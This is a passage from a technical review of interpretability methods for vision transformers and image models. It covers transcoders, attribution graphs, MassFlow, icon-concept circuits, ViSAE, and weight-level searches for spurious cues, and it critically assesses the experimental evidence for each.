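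Chatzoudis and colleagues also ran the ablations at the [CLS] token alone. Since the last layer's patch outputs can't affect the prediction, the two versions should differ only if they rank the sources differently, presumably because one averages the scores over all tokens and the other uses only those of the [CLS] token. If so, this is a poor result for scores meant to identify what matters at the [CLS] token, because a ranking based almost entirely on patches worked about as well as the token's own. On CIFAR-100 and COCO, dropping the patch-based ranking's top source even did more damage, with divergences of 0.080 and 0.162 compared with 0.070 and 0.116 for the [CLS] ranking. On ImageNet-100, the [CLS] ranking did better, at 0.273 compared with 0.232.

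### Whether the cross-layer connections help

Using a separate transcoder for each layer replaces the MLPs about as well as a CLT does. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained such transcoders for ViT-B/32 with the same ReLU-Top-$k$ rule. With every MLP replaced at all tokens, the per-layer transcoders scored 53.89% on CIFAR-100, 39.54% on COCO and 70.10% on ImageNet-100, slightly higher than the CLT on all three. When the MLPs were replaced only at the [CLS] token, the CLT was ahead by at most 0.4 points. The per-layer version needs 12 decoder matrices instead of the CLT's 78, and it predicts each output from at most 128 active features. In language models, however, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the original model's outputs more often than per-layer transcoders.

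In the vision transformer, the main argument for a CLT is therefore that it shows contributions from one layer to another. But these are the CLT's contributions, and the network may work differently. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 builds a wheel from curves, and the MLP in layer 8 writes "car" when a wheel is present. If curves alone predict "car" well enough, the CLT can write "car" into layer 8's output directly from a curve feature in layer 3, and the explanation then omits the wheel. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a CLT has a different causal structure from the model it imitates, which increases the risk that the two use different mechanisms. A per-layer transcoder can't write to layer 8's output directly from layer 3, because its layer 8 features read the stream as it arrives at that layer.

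To check for the shortcut, one could remove the wheel from the original network's stream after layer 3. If the MLP in layer 8 then stops writing "car", the credit given to layer 3's curve feature was misleading. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't run this kind of test. Their ablations remove terms from the CLT's sum and leave the original network's earlier layers unchanged, so they test which parts of the CLT's prediction matter but not which layers the vision transformer relies on.

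## Tracing paths through transcoder features

Unlike a division of an MLP's output among source layers, an attribution graph shows which features in those layers matter for a single input and how one feature leads to another. Its nodes are the transcoder features active on that input, and its edges measure how much each one adds to later features and to the class score. Ameisen and colleagues developed these graphs for language models, building on work by Dunefsky and colleagues. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them to study how CLIP and DINOv2 recognise icons of abstract concepts such as "angry".

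### Making the network linear for one input

To deal with the non-linearity of attention, normalisation and the MLPs, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one input. They run the original network on that input and record its attention weights and layer normalisation denominators. They then replace every MLP with its transcoder, hold the recorded values constant, and add each transcoder's error term as a fixed vector. On this input, the replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original network.

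The only non-linear step left is the rule that decides whether a feature fires. A feature's score before that rule, its pre-activation, is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and decoder vector $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ has encoder vector $e_t$. The source adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. The residual connections and the fixed attention and normalisation carry this vector to the target, which together amounts to multiplying it by a matrix $J$. The target's encoder then takes a dot product with what arrives, so the weight of the edge is

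$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\;e_t^\top J\,d_s$$

If both features are at the same token and no attention head is involved, $J$ does little more than divide by the fixed denominator. The edge is then the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector, divided by that denominator. The dot product is the same for every image, so only the activation and the denominator change between images.

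A simple example has a residual stream of two numbers and no normalisation or biases. On one patch of an icon, an "orange" feature has activation 2 and decoder vector (1, 1), and a "pointed" feature has activation 4 and decoder vector (0, 1). A later "fire" feature has encoder vector (1, 0.5). The edge from orange is 2 · 1.5 = 3 and the edge from pointed is 4 · 0.5 = 2. If the error term is (−1, 0), its edge is −1, and the pre-activation of fire is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

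An attention head can carry the contribution of a "fire" feature from an image patch to the [CLS] token. Suppose fire's activation is 4, the [CLS] token attends to the patch with a weight of 0.25, and the head copies vectors unchanged. If an "anger" feature at the [CLS] token has an encoder vector whose dot product with fire's decoder vector is 2, the edge from fire to anger is 4 · 0.25 · 2 = 2.

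In a transcoder graph, unlike in the residual replacement model, each node represents part of an MLP's output, and its edges can skip layers. The graph therefore separates what the MLPs compute from what the residual stream carries.

The graph treats the attention weight of 0.25 as given, so its edges, like the corrected gradients described earlier, leave out any effect that fire has on where the head attends. Ameisen and colleagues show that this can hide the interesting part of a computation. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended there.

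The exact match on one input is also no evidence that the transcoders and the network use the same mechanism, because the error terms guarantee it. Ameisen and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing features and comparing the effects. In their 18-layer language model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the effects in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

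### Icons of abstract concepts

Ding and colleagues suspect that vision transformers recognise abstract concepts through something like metonymy, in which one thing stands for another that belongs to the same situation, as a crown can stand for a monarch. CLIP's training captions contain few abstract words, and "angry" doesn't name an object that a picture can show, but an icon can show fire or a scowling face. The researchers hypothesise that the network detects such concrete things first and uses them to recognise the concept.

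They chose the concepts from a database in which people had rated how concrete each word is and how easily it brings an image to mind (its imageability). With both ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, they kept words below 0.6 for concreteness and above 0.4 for imageability. "Chemistry", for example, is abstract but easy to picture as test tubes. This left 1,355 concepts, for which they collected 269,610 icons from Flaticon, about 200 per concept. They set aside ten icons per concept for tracing and used the rest as a reference set to label features.

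They also sorted the icons by whether they contain the concept's written name. The "visual icon" subset (261,949 images) doesn't contain the name, "visual text" (3,735) consists mainly of the written name, and "mix" (3,926) combines the name with other pictures. Text-recognition software found characters in 1.0% of the first subset and 99.8% of each of the other two. They traced 1,000 probe images from each subset, ten for each of 100 concepts. The ViT-B/32 version of OpenCLIP ranked the right concept first for 74.3% of the images.

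GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the labels. It listed ten visible elements for each reference icon, and the researchers pooled the lists into a vocabulary for each concept. The model then marked which vocabulary words applied to each icon, and whether the icon expressed each word as a perceptual property such as colour or shape, an object, an abstract idea, or written text. People who checked the lists marked an average of 0.68 words out of ten as missing from the icon, compared with 8.36 for random lists.

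To label a feature, Ding and colleagues correlated its activation with the presence of each word across the concept's reference icons. For each traced image, they then kept the ten best matches among the words GPT-5-nano had found in that image.

The last step makes the features look simpler than they are. If a feature responds to both red and circles, it is labeled only "red" on an image without a circle, so the reader can't tell that it is polysemantic. Labels also can't include anything the annotating model missed, even though an explanation should reveal cues that nobody noticed. If most angry icons with fire in them are also orange, the correlations can't distinguish a fire feature from an orange one.

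### Features and edges in the icon graphs

Ding and colleagues trained a transcoder with 49,152 features for each layer, using ImageNet photographs. Replacing all 12 of CLIP's MLPs with these transcoders lowered accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9% and left 90.2% of the top predictions unchanged. The cross-layer transcoders for ViT-B/32 lost far more accuracy on two of three datasets in the cascaded tests described earlier.

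However, these transcoders keep 1,024 features active per token, eight times as many as the cross-layer transcoders keep in each layer. The vectors they reconstruct have only 768 dimensions, and 768 independent directions are enough to write any such vector exactly if the weights can be positive or negative. A transcoder still has to compute its active features and their weights from the MLP's input, so an accurate reconstruction isn't guaranteed. But with so many active features, an accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that each feature corresponds to a separate step in the MLP's computation.

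About 5% of the features, or roughly 29,500 across the 12 layers, are active on any one image. The researchers therefore focused on the most strongly activated ones. Their circuits contain between 16 and 643 features, with an average of 162.

It isn't clear how these circuits account for attention. Ding and colleagues define an edge as the source's activation times a gradient. In their appendix, they reduce this gradient to the direct product of a decoder and an encoder vector, a reduction that holds for two features at the same token. They refer to Dunefsky and colleagues for a derivation that includes attention, but don't state whether the icon graphs include paths through attention.

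A "fire" feature on a patch can reach the [CLS] token only through attention, so a graph of direct products alone would have no valid path from the patch to the logit. Averaging over patches, as Ding and colleagues do with the activations, would hide the missing path because it puts the features of all patches into the same nodes. It would also discard the layout of the icon.

Their graphs have no nodes for error terms. They also treat each transcoder's selection of 1,024 features as fixed, even though small changes can alter it.

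### MassFlow

To rank the features, Ding and colleagues define a quantity called MassFlow. They keep only edges with positive weights, give the logit a MassFlow of 1, and work backwards. Each node passes its own MassFlow to its sources in proportion to the weights of their edges:

$$\text{MF}(s) = \sum_{t}\frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'}A_{s'\to t}}\,\text{MF}(t)$$

Suppose "red" and "orange" features in layer 1 feed a "fire" feature in layer 5. The "fire" and "red" features both raise the "angry" logit, while a "blue" feature lowers it.

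| Edge | Weight | Share of the target's positive input | MassFlow passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| fire → angry | 6 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| red → angry | 2 | 2/8 | 0.25 |
| red → fire | 3 | 3/4 | 0.56 |
| orange → fire | 1 | 1/4 | 0.19 |
| blue → angry | −3 | – | 0 |

Fire has a MassFlow of 0.75, red has 0.81 and orange has 0.19. They add up to 1.75 because the 0.75 that reaches fire counts again when fire passes it to red and orange. If we walk backwards from the logit, choosing each incoming edge with a probability equal to its share, a node's MassFlow is the probability that we visit it, and the sum over all features is the average number of features we visit.

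The blue feature gets no MassFlow, although it lowers the logit from 8 to 5. Like the signed ranking in the residual replacement model, MassFlow is therefore less useful for explaining mistakes.

### From colours to concepts

In CLIP, MassFlow is concentrated in the early and middle layers, peaking at layers 0–1 and 4–5 and dropping sharply after layer 6. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that the network establishes its main routes early. But some of the pattern comes from the measure itself, because a backward walk has more chances to visit an early layer than a late one. If every node drew equally on the embedding and all earlier layers, the total MassFlow would be 0.50 in layer 0 and only 0.08 in layer 11. This wouldn't produce the second peak at layers 4–5, so that peak is the more interesting part of the result.

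Perceptual features have the largest share of MassFlow throughout the network, but the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text gradually grow with depth. In a separate check of 375 labels, human annotators reached a majority on 319 and agreed with the automatic category for 84.6% of those. DINOv2 shows similar trends across its layers. Because DINOv2 has no text encoder to define a target such as "angry", the researchers traced its similarity to the average vector of the concept's reference icons. They also tried a target built from the decoder vectors of features associated with the concept.

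Ding and colleagues then grouped 199,140 paths by the categories of the features along them. This analysis leaves out nearly a quarter of the images because none of their paths met the threshold for inclusion. Perceptual features dominate many paths from start to finish, and object features dominate others. One path for "merry" ends with a feature labelled "snowflake, white". The similarity in meaning between the labels and the concept's name, measured with a language model, rises along some paths but stays flat, peaks early, or dips and recovers along others.

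In CLIP, the visual-text images, which contain written words, have a well-separated group of paths that starts with perceptual features and ends with textual ones. For example, one path for "bang" runs from "black, stroke" to "cartoon, bright", then to "font" and the logit. The labelling method makes such paths more likely, because a feature can get a textual label only on an image where the annotating model detected text.

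The comparison with DINOv2 is better evidence, because DINOv2's text-dominated paths are much weaker on the same images with the same annotations. This difference is expected, since DINOv2 was trained without captions, and it fits CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks. A stronger test would suppress the textual features and check whether CLIP stops recognising the written names but still recognises the pictures.

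### Are the intermediate features metonymic?

Ding and colleagues sampled 300 links between high-MassFlow labels and target concepts, and asked annotators why the labelled thing helps to communicate the concept, avoiding technical terms such as "metonymy". Each link received three judgements. Among the links with a majority judgement, 45.6% were metonymic, meaning that the label names a specific cue from the same thing, event or situation as the concept. In another 21.3% the label named the concept directly, and in 7.7% it represented the concept by convention or comparison. In total, 74.6% had a relation specific to the target, compared with 22.9% of 75 control links with the wrong target.

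This shows that the labels suit the concepts, but labels for almost anything visible in the icons could suit them too. Designers put fire in an angry icon because people associate fire with anger, and the labels include only words that apply to the icon. A better control would keep the correct target and use low-MassFlow labels from the same image. If those labels had target-specific relations just as often, the audit would reflect how people draw icons and reveal little about which cues CLIP uses.

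Ding and colleagues also tested whether the links simply reflect which words appear together in captions. They compared each word's MassFlow with how much more often than chance the word shares a caption with the concept's name. The captions came from DataComp-1B, the dataset used to train this version of CLIP. The rank correlation averaged only about 0.07, and between 0% and 5% of concepts had a significant correlation after correction for multiple tests. They conclude that the circuits don't simply copy caption statistics.

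The low correlation is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Errors in the labels or in MassFlow would also weaken the correlation. CLIP can learn from both the images and their captions. If many training images captioned "angry" contain fire, CLIP could learn the association even if no caption mentions fire. Testing this would require counting what appears in the training images.

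### Noise and recovery

To test whether the paths affect the prediction, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of the features along them. They selected paths in order of flow, largest first, until the features covered a chosen share of MassFlow. When the features covered half the MassFlow and the noise was at its second-highest level, the negative log-probability of the correct label rose by more than 2, so the label's probability fell more than sevenfold ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

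They compared this with adding noise to the same number of random features outside the circuit. At the highest noise level, disturbing circuit features raised the negative log-probability by 1.45 to 3.40, depending on how many they disturbed, while disturbing random features raised it by at most 0.006. But about 95% of features are inactive on a given image, so most of the random features were probably inactive. If the noise is proportional to what a feature writes, disturbing an inactive feature changes nothing. Features outside the circuit with activations similar to those inside it would be a fairer control.

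A second experiment kept the circuit and disrupted everything else. The logit fell almost as low as when everything was disrupted, which was no better than when a random circuit of the same size was kept. Restoring the 3% of outside features with the highest activations brought the logit back to 50% of its original value, and restoring 4% brought it back to 98%. When the researchers kept a random circuit instead, the logit stayed low no matter how many outside features they restored.

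Ding and colleagues describe the circuit as a necessary backbone that needs only a small supplement. The evidence that it is necessary is fairly good, but the supplement may not be small. If the percentages refer to all 589,824 features, 4% is about 23,600, roughly 145 times as many as the average circuit contains and about 80% of the features active on a typical image. The circuit would then be necessary for the prediction but far from sufficient to explain it.

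The researchers suggest using such circuits to check how AI agents interpret icons on a screen. In one of their examples, a "BEST PRICE" badge led Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to choose the medium package, although the large one cost less per gram. They show only the model's behaviour and don't trace a circuit for it.

### Attribution graphs in image generators

*DifFRACT* applies the same method to FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. It traces the part of the network that processes text and image tokens in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The graphs include these attention routes with fixed weights, so an edge can lead from a text feature to an image feature. Each graph explains one feature at one step rather than a whole image.

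The text stream's share of the influence, averaged over 20 target features, fell from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Interventions confirmed that the early steps matter. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

The graph also includes negative edges. One text feature that fires on the word "dog" has negative edges to features for cats. Inverting it alone never turned a dog into a cat, and suppressing only the dog features did so in 1 of 36 images. Doing both produced a cat in 13 of 36. The combined intervention used different strengths from the separate ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the negative edges. But a method that keeps only positive edges, such as MassFlow, would have missed this feature.

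*DifFRACT* also compares features chosen from a graph with features chosen without one, a comparison missing from the freight-car experiment. When a prompt asks for a white stop sign, FLUX tends to draw a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three text features, varying how they chose the text features, and tested eight prompts with 30 images each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
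|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red + the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red + the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red + the three most often active together with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red + three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Edits chosen with the graph did better than those chosen by co-activation at producing the requested colour, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Their clearer advantage is that they destroyed fewer objects. Three of the eight prompts came from the experiment for which the researchers had picked the graph's features, which may have favoured the graph somewhat. Even so, this is direct evidence that tracing connections can improve the choice of what to edit, and someone could run the same kind of test on a vision transformer's spurious features.

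In the researchers' pruned graphs, other features account for 46% of the pre-activation of target image features, and error terms account for 30%. For target text features, other features account for 84%. The icon graphs have no error nodes, so no such figure is available for them.

### Vision-language models

*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma-3-4B answers questions about images. Gemma's image encoder, SigLIP, converts the picture into 4,096 patch tokens. Gemma pools these into 256 image tokens and passes them to its 34-layer language model. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders only for the language model, so their graphs start after the image encoder.

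Within the language model, Yang and colleagues found features that combine visual and semantic content only from around layer 20. In one experiment, they gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet", suppressed the visual features for Mars, and activated features from a circuit for Earth. Later features and the answer then changed to match Earth. People selected and grouped the features by hand, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this effort makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

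Yang and colleagues also examined why the model outputs "five" when asked how many fingers are on a six-fingered hand. In the graph, features for hands strongly activate features for the number five, while the visual features for six stay weak. They suspect that the image encoder, SigLIP, contributes by emphasising the general idea of a hand over the number of fingers. They can't trace that part of the error because the graph starts from the encoder's output. They use SigLIP's attention maps to suggest what each image token represents, but report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Tracing the encoder's part in the error would require transcoders inside SigLIP itself, like those Ding and colleagues trained for CLIP's image encoder.

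## Circuits of named concepts and circuits read from the weights

When people trace a circuit on a single image, they usually label its features afterwards, so the labels depend on who looks and which pictures they see. A circuit found in one photograph of a school bus may also not hold for another. One research group worked on both problems in 2026. Its toolbox ViSAE names features automatically from a fixed vocabulary, and its later method reads the connections between features from the weights of a cross-layer transcoder.

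### ViSAE's images and vocabulary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ViSAE in *Inside the Visual Mind*. ViSAE consists of a collection of images and words, algorithms for naming and connecting features, and tools for auditing and editing a model.

An SAE can learn a feature for "striped" only if its training images include enough striped things, and an automatic method can label that feature "striped" only if the word is on its list. ViSAE therefore starts with a "probing suite" of 64,000 images and 16,000 concepts. The concepts have four levels, loosely based on the parts of the brain that process vision. The levels are primitive concepts (colours, edges and curves), intermediate concepts (textures and shapes), objects and their parts, and scene-level concepts for motions and relations, such as "jumping" or "above".

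According to the abstract of *Inside the Visual Mind*, the suite's "concept coverage efficiency" is 20 times that of ImageNet. ImageNet's training set, with about 1.28 million images, is also 20 times as large as the suite, so the efficiency figure may mean that the suite covers about as many concepts with a twentieth of the images.

A fixed vocabulary makes shortcuts harder to find. *From What to How* (2025) warns that predefined concept sets tend to overlook features that come from biases in the training data, including spurious correlations. If a model relies on a photographer's watermark and the vocabulary has no word for watermarks, the feature will get the nearest available name, perhaps "lines". The same problem affects *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which builds concepts chosen by the user into the autoencoder instead of naming features afterwards.

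### Naming features automatically

ViSAE trains its SAEs on the probing images, then builds a dictionary by matching each feature to a concept in CLIP's image-text space. When a new image activates feature 1274, for example, the toolbox looks up the feature and returns "looking at". In the icon study, Ding and colleagues instead matched features to words that a language model had listed for each icon.

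Methods based on CLIP usually compare the images that most activate a feature with every entry in the vocabulary. If those images have an average similarity of 0.29 with "jumping" and 0.28 with "outdoors", the method names the feature "jumping", even though "outdoors" fits nearly as well. When the model under study is also a CLIP model, the names may repeat its mistaken associations.

According to the abstract, ViSAE's vocabulary improves interpretation accuracy by 28.7% over existing concept sets. This figure compares vocabularies and doesn't measure how often a name is right. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) tested names more directly. GPT-4.1 was shown some images that activate a feature and some that don't, and was asked to describe the feature. It then used only that description to predict which new images would activate the feature.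 This is the stricter test suggested earlier for human labels.

They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted images that activate the feature with the share of activating images that the model correctly predicts. Random guessing scores about 50%. For SAE features from synthetic faces, tissue slides and satellite images, the best settings scored between 67% and 71%. Showing more examples helped on all three datasets.

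The images that activate a feature most strongly, which researchers usually look at first, were often a poor choice for naming it. Using only these images lowered the score from 69.9% to 63.6% for tissue slides and from 71.2% to 65.0% for satellite images. Meissen and colleagues note, for example, that a feature for weakly stained tissue may fire most strongly on empty slides. They also generated pairs of images intended to differ only in the feature. These pairs slightly improved the feature names for faces, where the generator can add or remove glasses, but made them worse for the other two datasets. In a satellite image of open water, for example, it isn't clear what should replace the water.

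To check the test itself, they trained linear probes to detect known face attributes. The true names of these attributes scored 88.2%, and automatic names scored 85.2%. So correct names score well on the test, and automatic naming can work well if the direction being named has a clear meaning.

A circuit is more vulnerable to wrong names than a single feature is. If 80% of names are right and errors are independent, the names along a five-feature path will all be right only about a third of the time.

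### Connecting concepts by switching them off

To trace a circuit, ViSAE sets one concept in a layer to zero and decodes the SAE's features back into an activation. It runs the next transformer block on this altered activation, encodes the result with the next layer's SAE, and records how much each concept's value falls there. If setting "sign" to zero lowers "stop sign" from 5 to 1 and "bus" from 6 to 5.5, the edges from "sign" to these concepts have strengths of 4 and 0.5. The baseline should be a reconstruction with no concept removed, because otherwise the SAE's reconstruction error would count as influence.

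In an example circuit for a school bus, colours lead to "grid" and "round", then to "sign", "vehicle" and "lights", and finally to "stop sign", "bus" and "flashing lights". ViSAE runs the real block on changed activations, whereas the residual replacement model estimates its edges from gradients. ViSAE therefore includes a concept's effect on where the attention heads attend. But it switches off one concept at a time, so it misses duplicates such as the two yellow-feather components from earlier. A large drop in the next layer also doesn't show that the prediction depends on the link.

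### What ViSAE found about spurious cues

Li and colleagues used the named concepts to sort about 1,900 failure images from 38 classes into seven kinds of failure, including colour bias, background shortcuts and confusion between a whole and its parts. For canoes that the model classified as paddles, the concepts that differed between right and wrong cases included "holding", "people" and "water". Li and colleagues seem to have assigned each class a single kind of failure, because the most common kind accounts for 23.7%, or nine of the 38 classes, and the other shares also correspond to whole numbers of classes. But two canoes can be misclassified for different reasons. The differing concepts also may not have caused the error. Switching off "people" and checking whether the answer changes to "canoe" would test that.

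Editing the concepts gives stronger evidence. In one photograph of a waterbird on land, the four strongest concepts were "bird" (7.09), "water" (3.90), "tree" (2.53) and "rock" (2.46), and the classifier predicted "landbird" with 54% confidence. Setting "tree" and "rock" to zero changed the prediction to "waterbird" with 89% confidence, while raising both to 5 instead increased the confidence in "landbird" to 94%.

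On Waterbirds, the abstract reports a 48.2% gain in worst-group accuracy, 23.8% better than existing methods. These are probably percentage points, since the group's later paper also writes percentage points with a percent sign. This would be a very large improvement, but it comes from naming the concepts and changing their values, which doesn't require tracing a circuit.

### A connection between two features

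ViSAE's circuits still describe one image at a time. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for connections that hold more generally. They trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on ImageNet for CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT. Each layer has 6,144 features, of which about 35 are active at a time. These settings are a compromise, because having more features, or more of them active at once, reproduced the MLPs better but made each feature less specific.

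If $e$ is a CLT feature's encoder vector and $d^{\ell}$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, the weight of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is

$$w_{s\to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\ell},\ e_t\Big\rangle$$

where the sum covers the layers from the source up to the one just before the target. Suppose a "curve" feature in layer 1 writes (1, 0) to the output of layer 1, (0.5, 1) to layer 2 and (0, 3) to layer 3. A "wheel" feature in layer 3 has the encoder vector (1, 2). It reads the stream before the MLP in layer 3 writes to it, so only the first two vectors count. They add up to (1.5, 1), and the weight is 1.5 · 1 + 1 · 2 = 3.5.

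This calculation requires no image. Ignoring normalisation, "curve" adds 7 to the score of "wheel" on a patch where "curve" has an activation of 2.

### Correcting for crowded directions

A large weight between two features can arise by chance. A feature in the last of 12 layers has 67,584 possible sources in the layers before it, and all of them share a stream of 768 numbers. If their directions were random, the best match would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.16 with that feature's encoder vector. A "petals" feature might therefore have a weight of 5 to "wheel" even though the two never fire together.

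Chen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying each weight by how often both features are active:

$$\hat w_{s\to t} = P(a_s>0 \text{ and } a_t>0)\; w_{s\to t}$$

If "curve" and "wheel" are active together in 4% of cases, their weight becomes 0.14. If "petals" and "wheel" are active together in 0.01% of cases, their weight becomes 0.0005.

They describe the resulting graph as input-invariant, but that is true only of the raw weights. The corrected weights also depend on the images used to count how often features fire together, so counting on street scenes would give different edges than counting on flowers. The method still avoids tracing every image and averaging the results.

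The full graph is far too large to read. To extract the part for one class, the researchers start from the last-layer features most active on images of that class and search backwards for the strongest connections, much as the residual replacement model does.

### Checking the links by ablation

To check the links, Chen and colleagues took 50 random ImageNet classes and, for each one, set the ten upstream features with the largest corrected weights to their average values. They repeated this with features chosen by raw weight alone, by how often features fire together, and at random. The table gives the average classification accuracy.

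| Model | Original | Random features | Raw weight | Firing together | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 48% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 62% |
| Supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 60% | 62% | 44% |

As in the icon study, most of the random features were probably inactive, so the features chosen for firing together are a better control. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 points, so disturbing ten active features doesn't fully explain the 38-point drop in CLIP. The evidence for DINO is weaker, because the corrected weights did only 5 points better than the raw ones. Removing random features in CLIP raised accuracy by 6 points, so a 5-point difference may not be meaningful.

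Like the tests of the residual replacement model, these ablations remove features and don't test individual connections. Testing the link from "curve" to "wheel" would require removing "curve" on images where both features are active and comparing the drop in "wheel" with the drop predicted from the weight. ViSAE's tracing algorithm already takes a similar measurement.

### What could happen and what did

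A weight-level connection describes what one feature could do to another, which can differ a lot from what it did on a particular image, as shown by a traced path. Suppose a "school bus" feature fires when its total input is above 2. Ten features, for parts such as windows, yellow panels and wheels, each have a weight of 0.3 to it. A "pencil" feature has a weight of 2.5, perhaps because pencils are also long and yellow.

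In an ordinary photograph of a school bus, the ten features each have an activation of 1 and "pencil" is inactive. The total input is 3, so the feature fires. "Pencil" ranks first by weight although it contributed nothing, and a search that keeps only the three strongest sources would leave out at least eight of the ten features that supplied the input. Removing any one of the ten leaves an input of 2.7 and seems to make little difference, but removing four leaves 1.8, and the feature stops firing.

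A strong weight can also go unused because the two features may fire on different patches, or because a third feature may write the opposite vector and cancel the effect. Correcting for whether features fire together would lower "pencil" in the ranking, but it would not necessarily raise the ten weaker sources, because the search still ranks each one separately.

The unused connection may still be worth knowing about, because "pencil" alone could make the "school bus" feature fire in a photograph of a giant pencil on a lawn. Tracing any number of ordinary bus photographs wouldn't reveal this risk, but the weights show the connection even if no one has traced a photograph of a pencil.

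### Searching for shortcuts

Chen and colleagues use this idea to search for spurious correlations. For each class, their target is the feature that most influences the logit. They compare the weight from each source to the target with how often the two fire together on images of the class from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome. They call a source "causal" if both numbers are high, "non-discriminative" if it often fires with the target but has a low weight, and "spurious" if it has a high weight but rarely fires with the target.

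In the supervised ViT, the spurious sources included graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Both shortcuts were already known and appeared in the repair experiments described earlier. The method found them without being given any shortcuts to look for, which is encouraging, but two known cases don't show how many false alarms it produces.

False alarms seem likely, because interference, according to Chen and colleagues, also produces high weights between features that rarely fire together. "Graffiti" and the accidental "petals" could therefore look the same. The corrected weights would remove many accidental connections but could also hide "graffiti". Suppose "wheel" has a raw weight of 3 to "freight car" and fires with it on 90% of images, while "graffiti" has a weight of 4 and fires with it on 8%. If the same images supply both counts, the corrected weights are 2.7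 and 0.32, and "graffiti" no longer stands out.

The definition of "spurious" is also questionable because it is based on frequency, which can't distinguish an object from its surroundings. If nearly every photograph of a zebra shows a savannah, a savannah feature that the model relies on will count as causal. A part of an animal that is rarely visible, such as the underside of a wing, may count as spurious.

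The search also isn't fully automatic, since a person still has to look at the top images to recognise that a feature represents graffiti. A vocabulary like ViSAE's could supply names for the CLT's features. The researchers could then run the search on all 1,000 classes and ablate the flagged cues to count how many are real shortcuts.

### Removing backgrounds with circuits

Chen and colleagues also trace circuits on individual images, using attribution patching and summing each edge over all tokens. In CLIP, these circuits scored on average 24.4% higher on faithfulness than circuits from SAEs with the same number of features and similar sparsity. If those SAEs reconstructed the whole residual stream, their task was harder, because a CLT only has to reproduce what the MLPs add.

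On Waterbirds, they traced one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from images with land backgrounds. They set the features found in only one circuit to average values, assuming that these identify the background and that features in both circuits identify the bird. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on CLIP ViT-B/32. SpLiCE describes CLIP's final image vector as a mixture of a few words, and a person chooses which land-related words to remove.

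| Features removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |
| By SAE circuits | 99% | 53% |
| By BatchTopK SAE circuits | 97% | 56% |
| By SpLiCE | 97% | 60% |
| By CLT circuits | 95% | 71% |

The random edit is a good control because it removes features that were highly active, and it makes the worst group's results much worse. But the table omits both groups with water backgrounds. An edit that pushed every answer towards "waterbird" would also improve the results for waterbirds on land, and most of the damage might then be among landbirds on water.

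The assumption about shared features may also fail. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so a feature for webbed feet might appear only in the water circuit and be removed as background. The procedure also requires knowing in advance which images show water and which show land.

The CLT's 23-point gain is about half the gain reported for ViSAE, which all three researchers helped develop but left out of this comparison. The two experiments may have used different classifiers, so the difference could be misleading. Still, there is no evidence yet that selecting features by circuit works better than selecting them by name.

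### Comparing whole models

The weights are the same for every image, so Chen and colleagues could add up the edges between each pair of layers and compare models. CLIP had dense connections among its deep layers, DINO had its strongest connections in the shallow and middle layers, and the supervised ViT mostly connected neighbouring layers. Chen and colleagues relate DINO's pattern to its strength at tasks that need a prediction for every pixel, such as outlining objects.

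The explanation is plausible, but the patterns might partly reflect how each CLT distributed its features across layers, because CLT training favours early features. Training several CLTs on the same model would show whether the differences between models are larger than the differences between training runs.

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ also leaves out attention, as do the direct products discussed for the icon graphs. If "wheel" in one patch contributes to "school bus" at the [CLS] token, an attention head transforms the vector on the way, so the weight between the two features can be close to zero even when the connection is important.

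## Attention between patches and the way back to the pixels

Attention heads move information between patches. Most of the graphs described so far average out this movement, hold it fixed or, when they replace only the MLPs, keep the original heads for it. So they don't show which part of the image made a feature fire, or why a head attended where it did.

### A feature that fires in the wrong place

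Suppose an image has three patches, showing spilled pills, a frowning face and a bare floor. The pills token carries 6 units of something that a later "despair" feature responds to, the face token carries 5, and the floor token carries none. The feature reads only what one attention head writes:

| Patch where the feature is read | Attention to pills / face / floor | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 1.1 |
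| Face | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Floor | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 5.0 |

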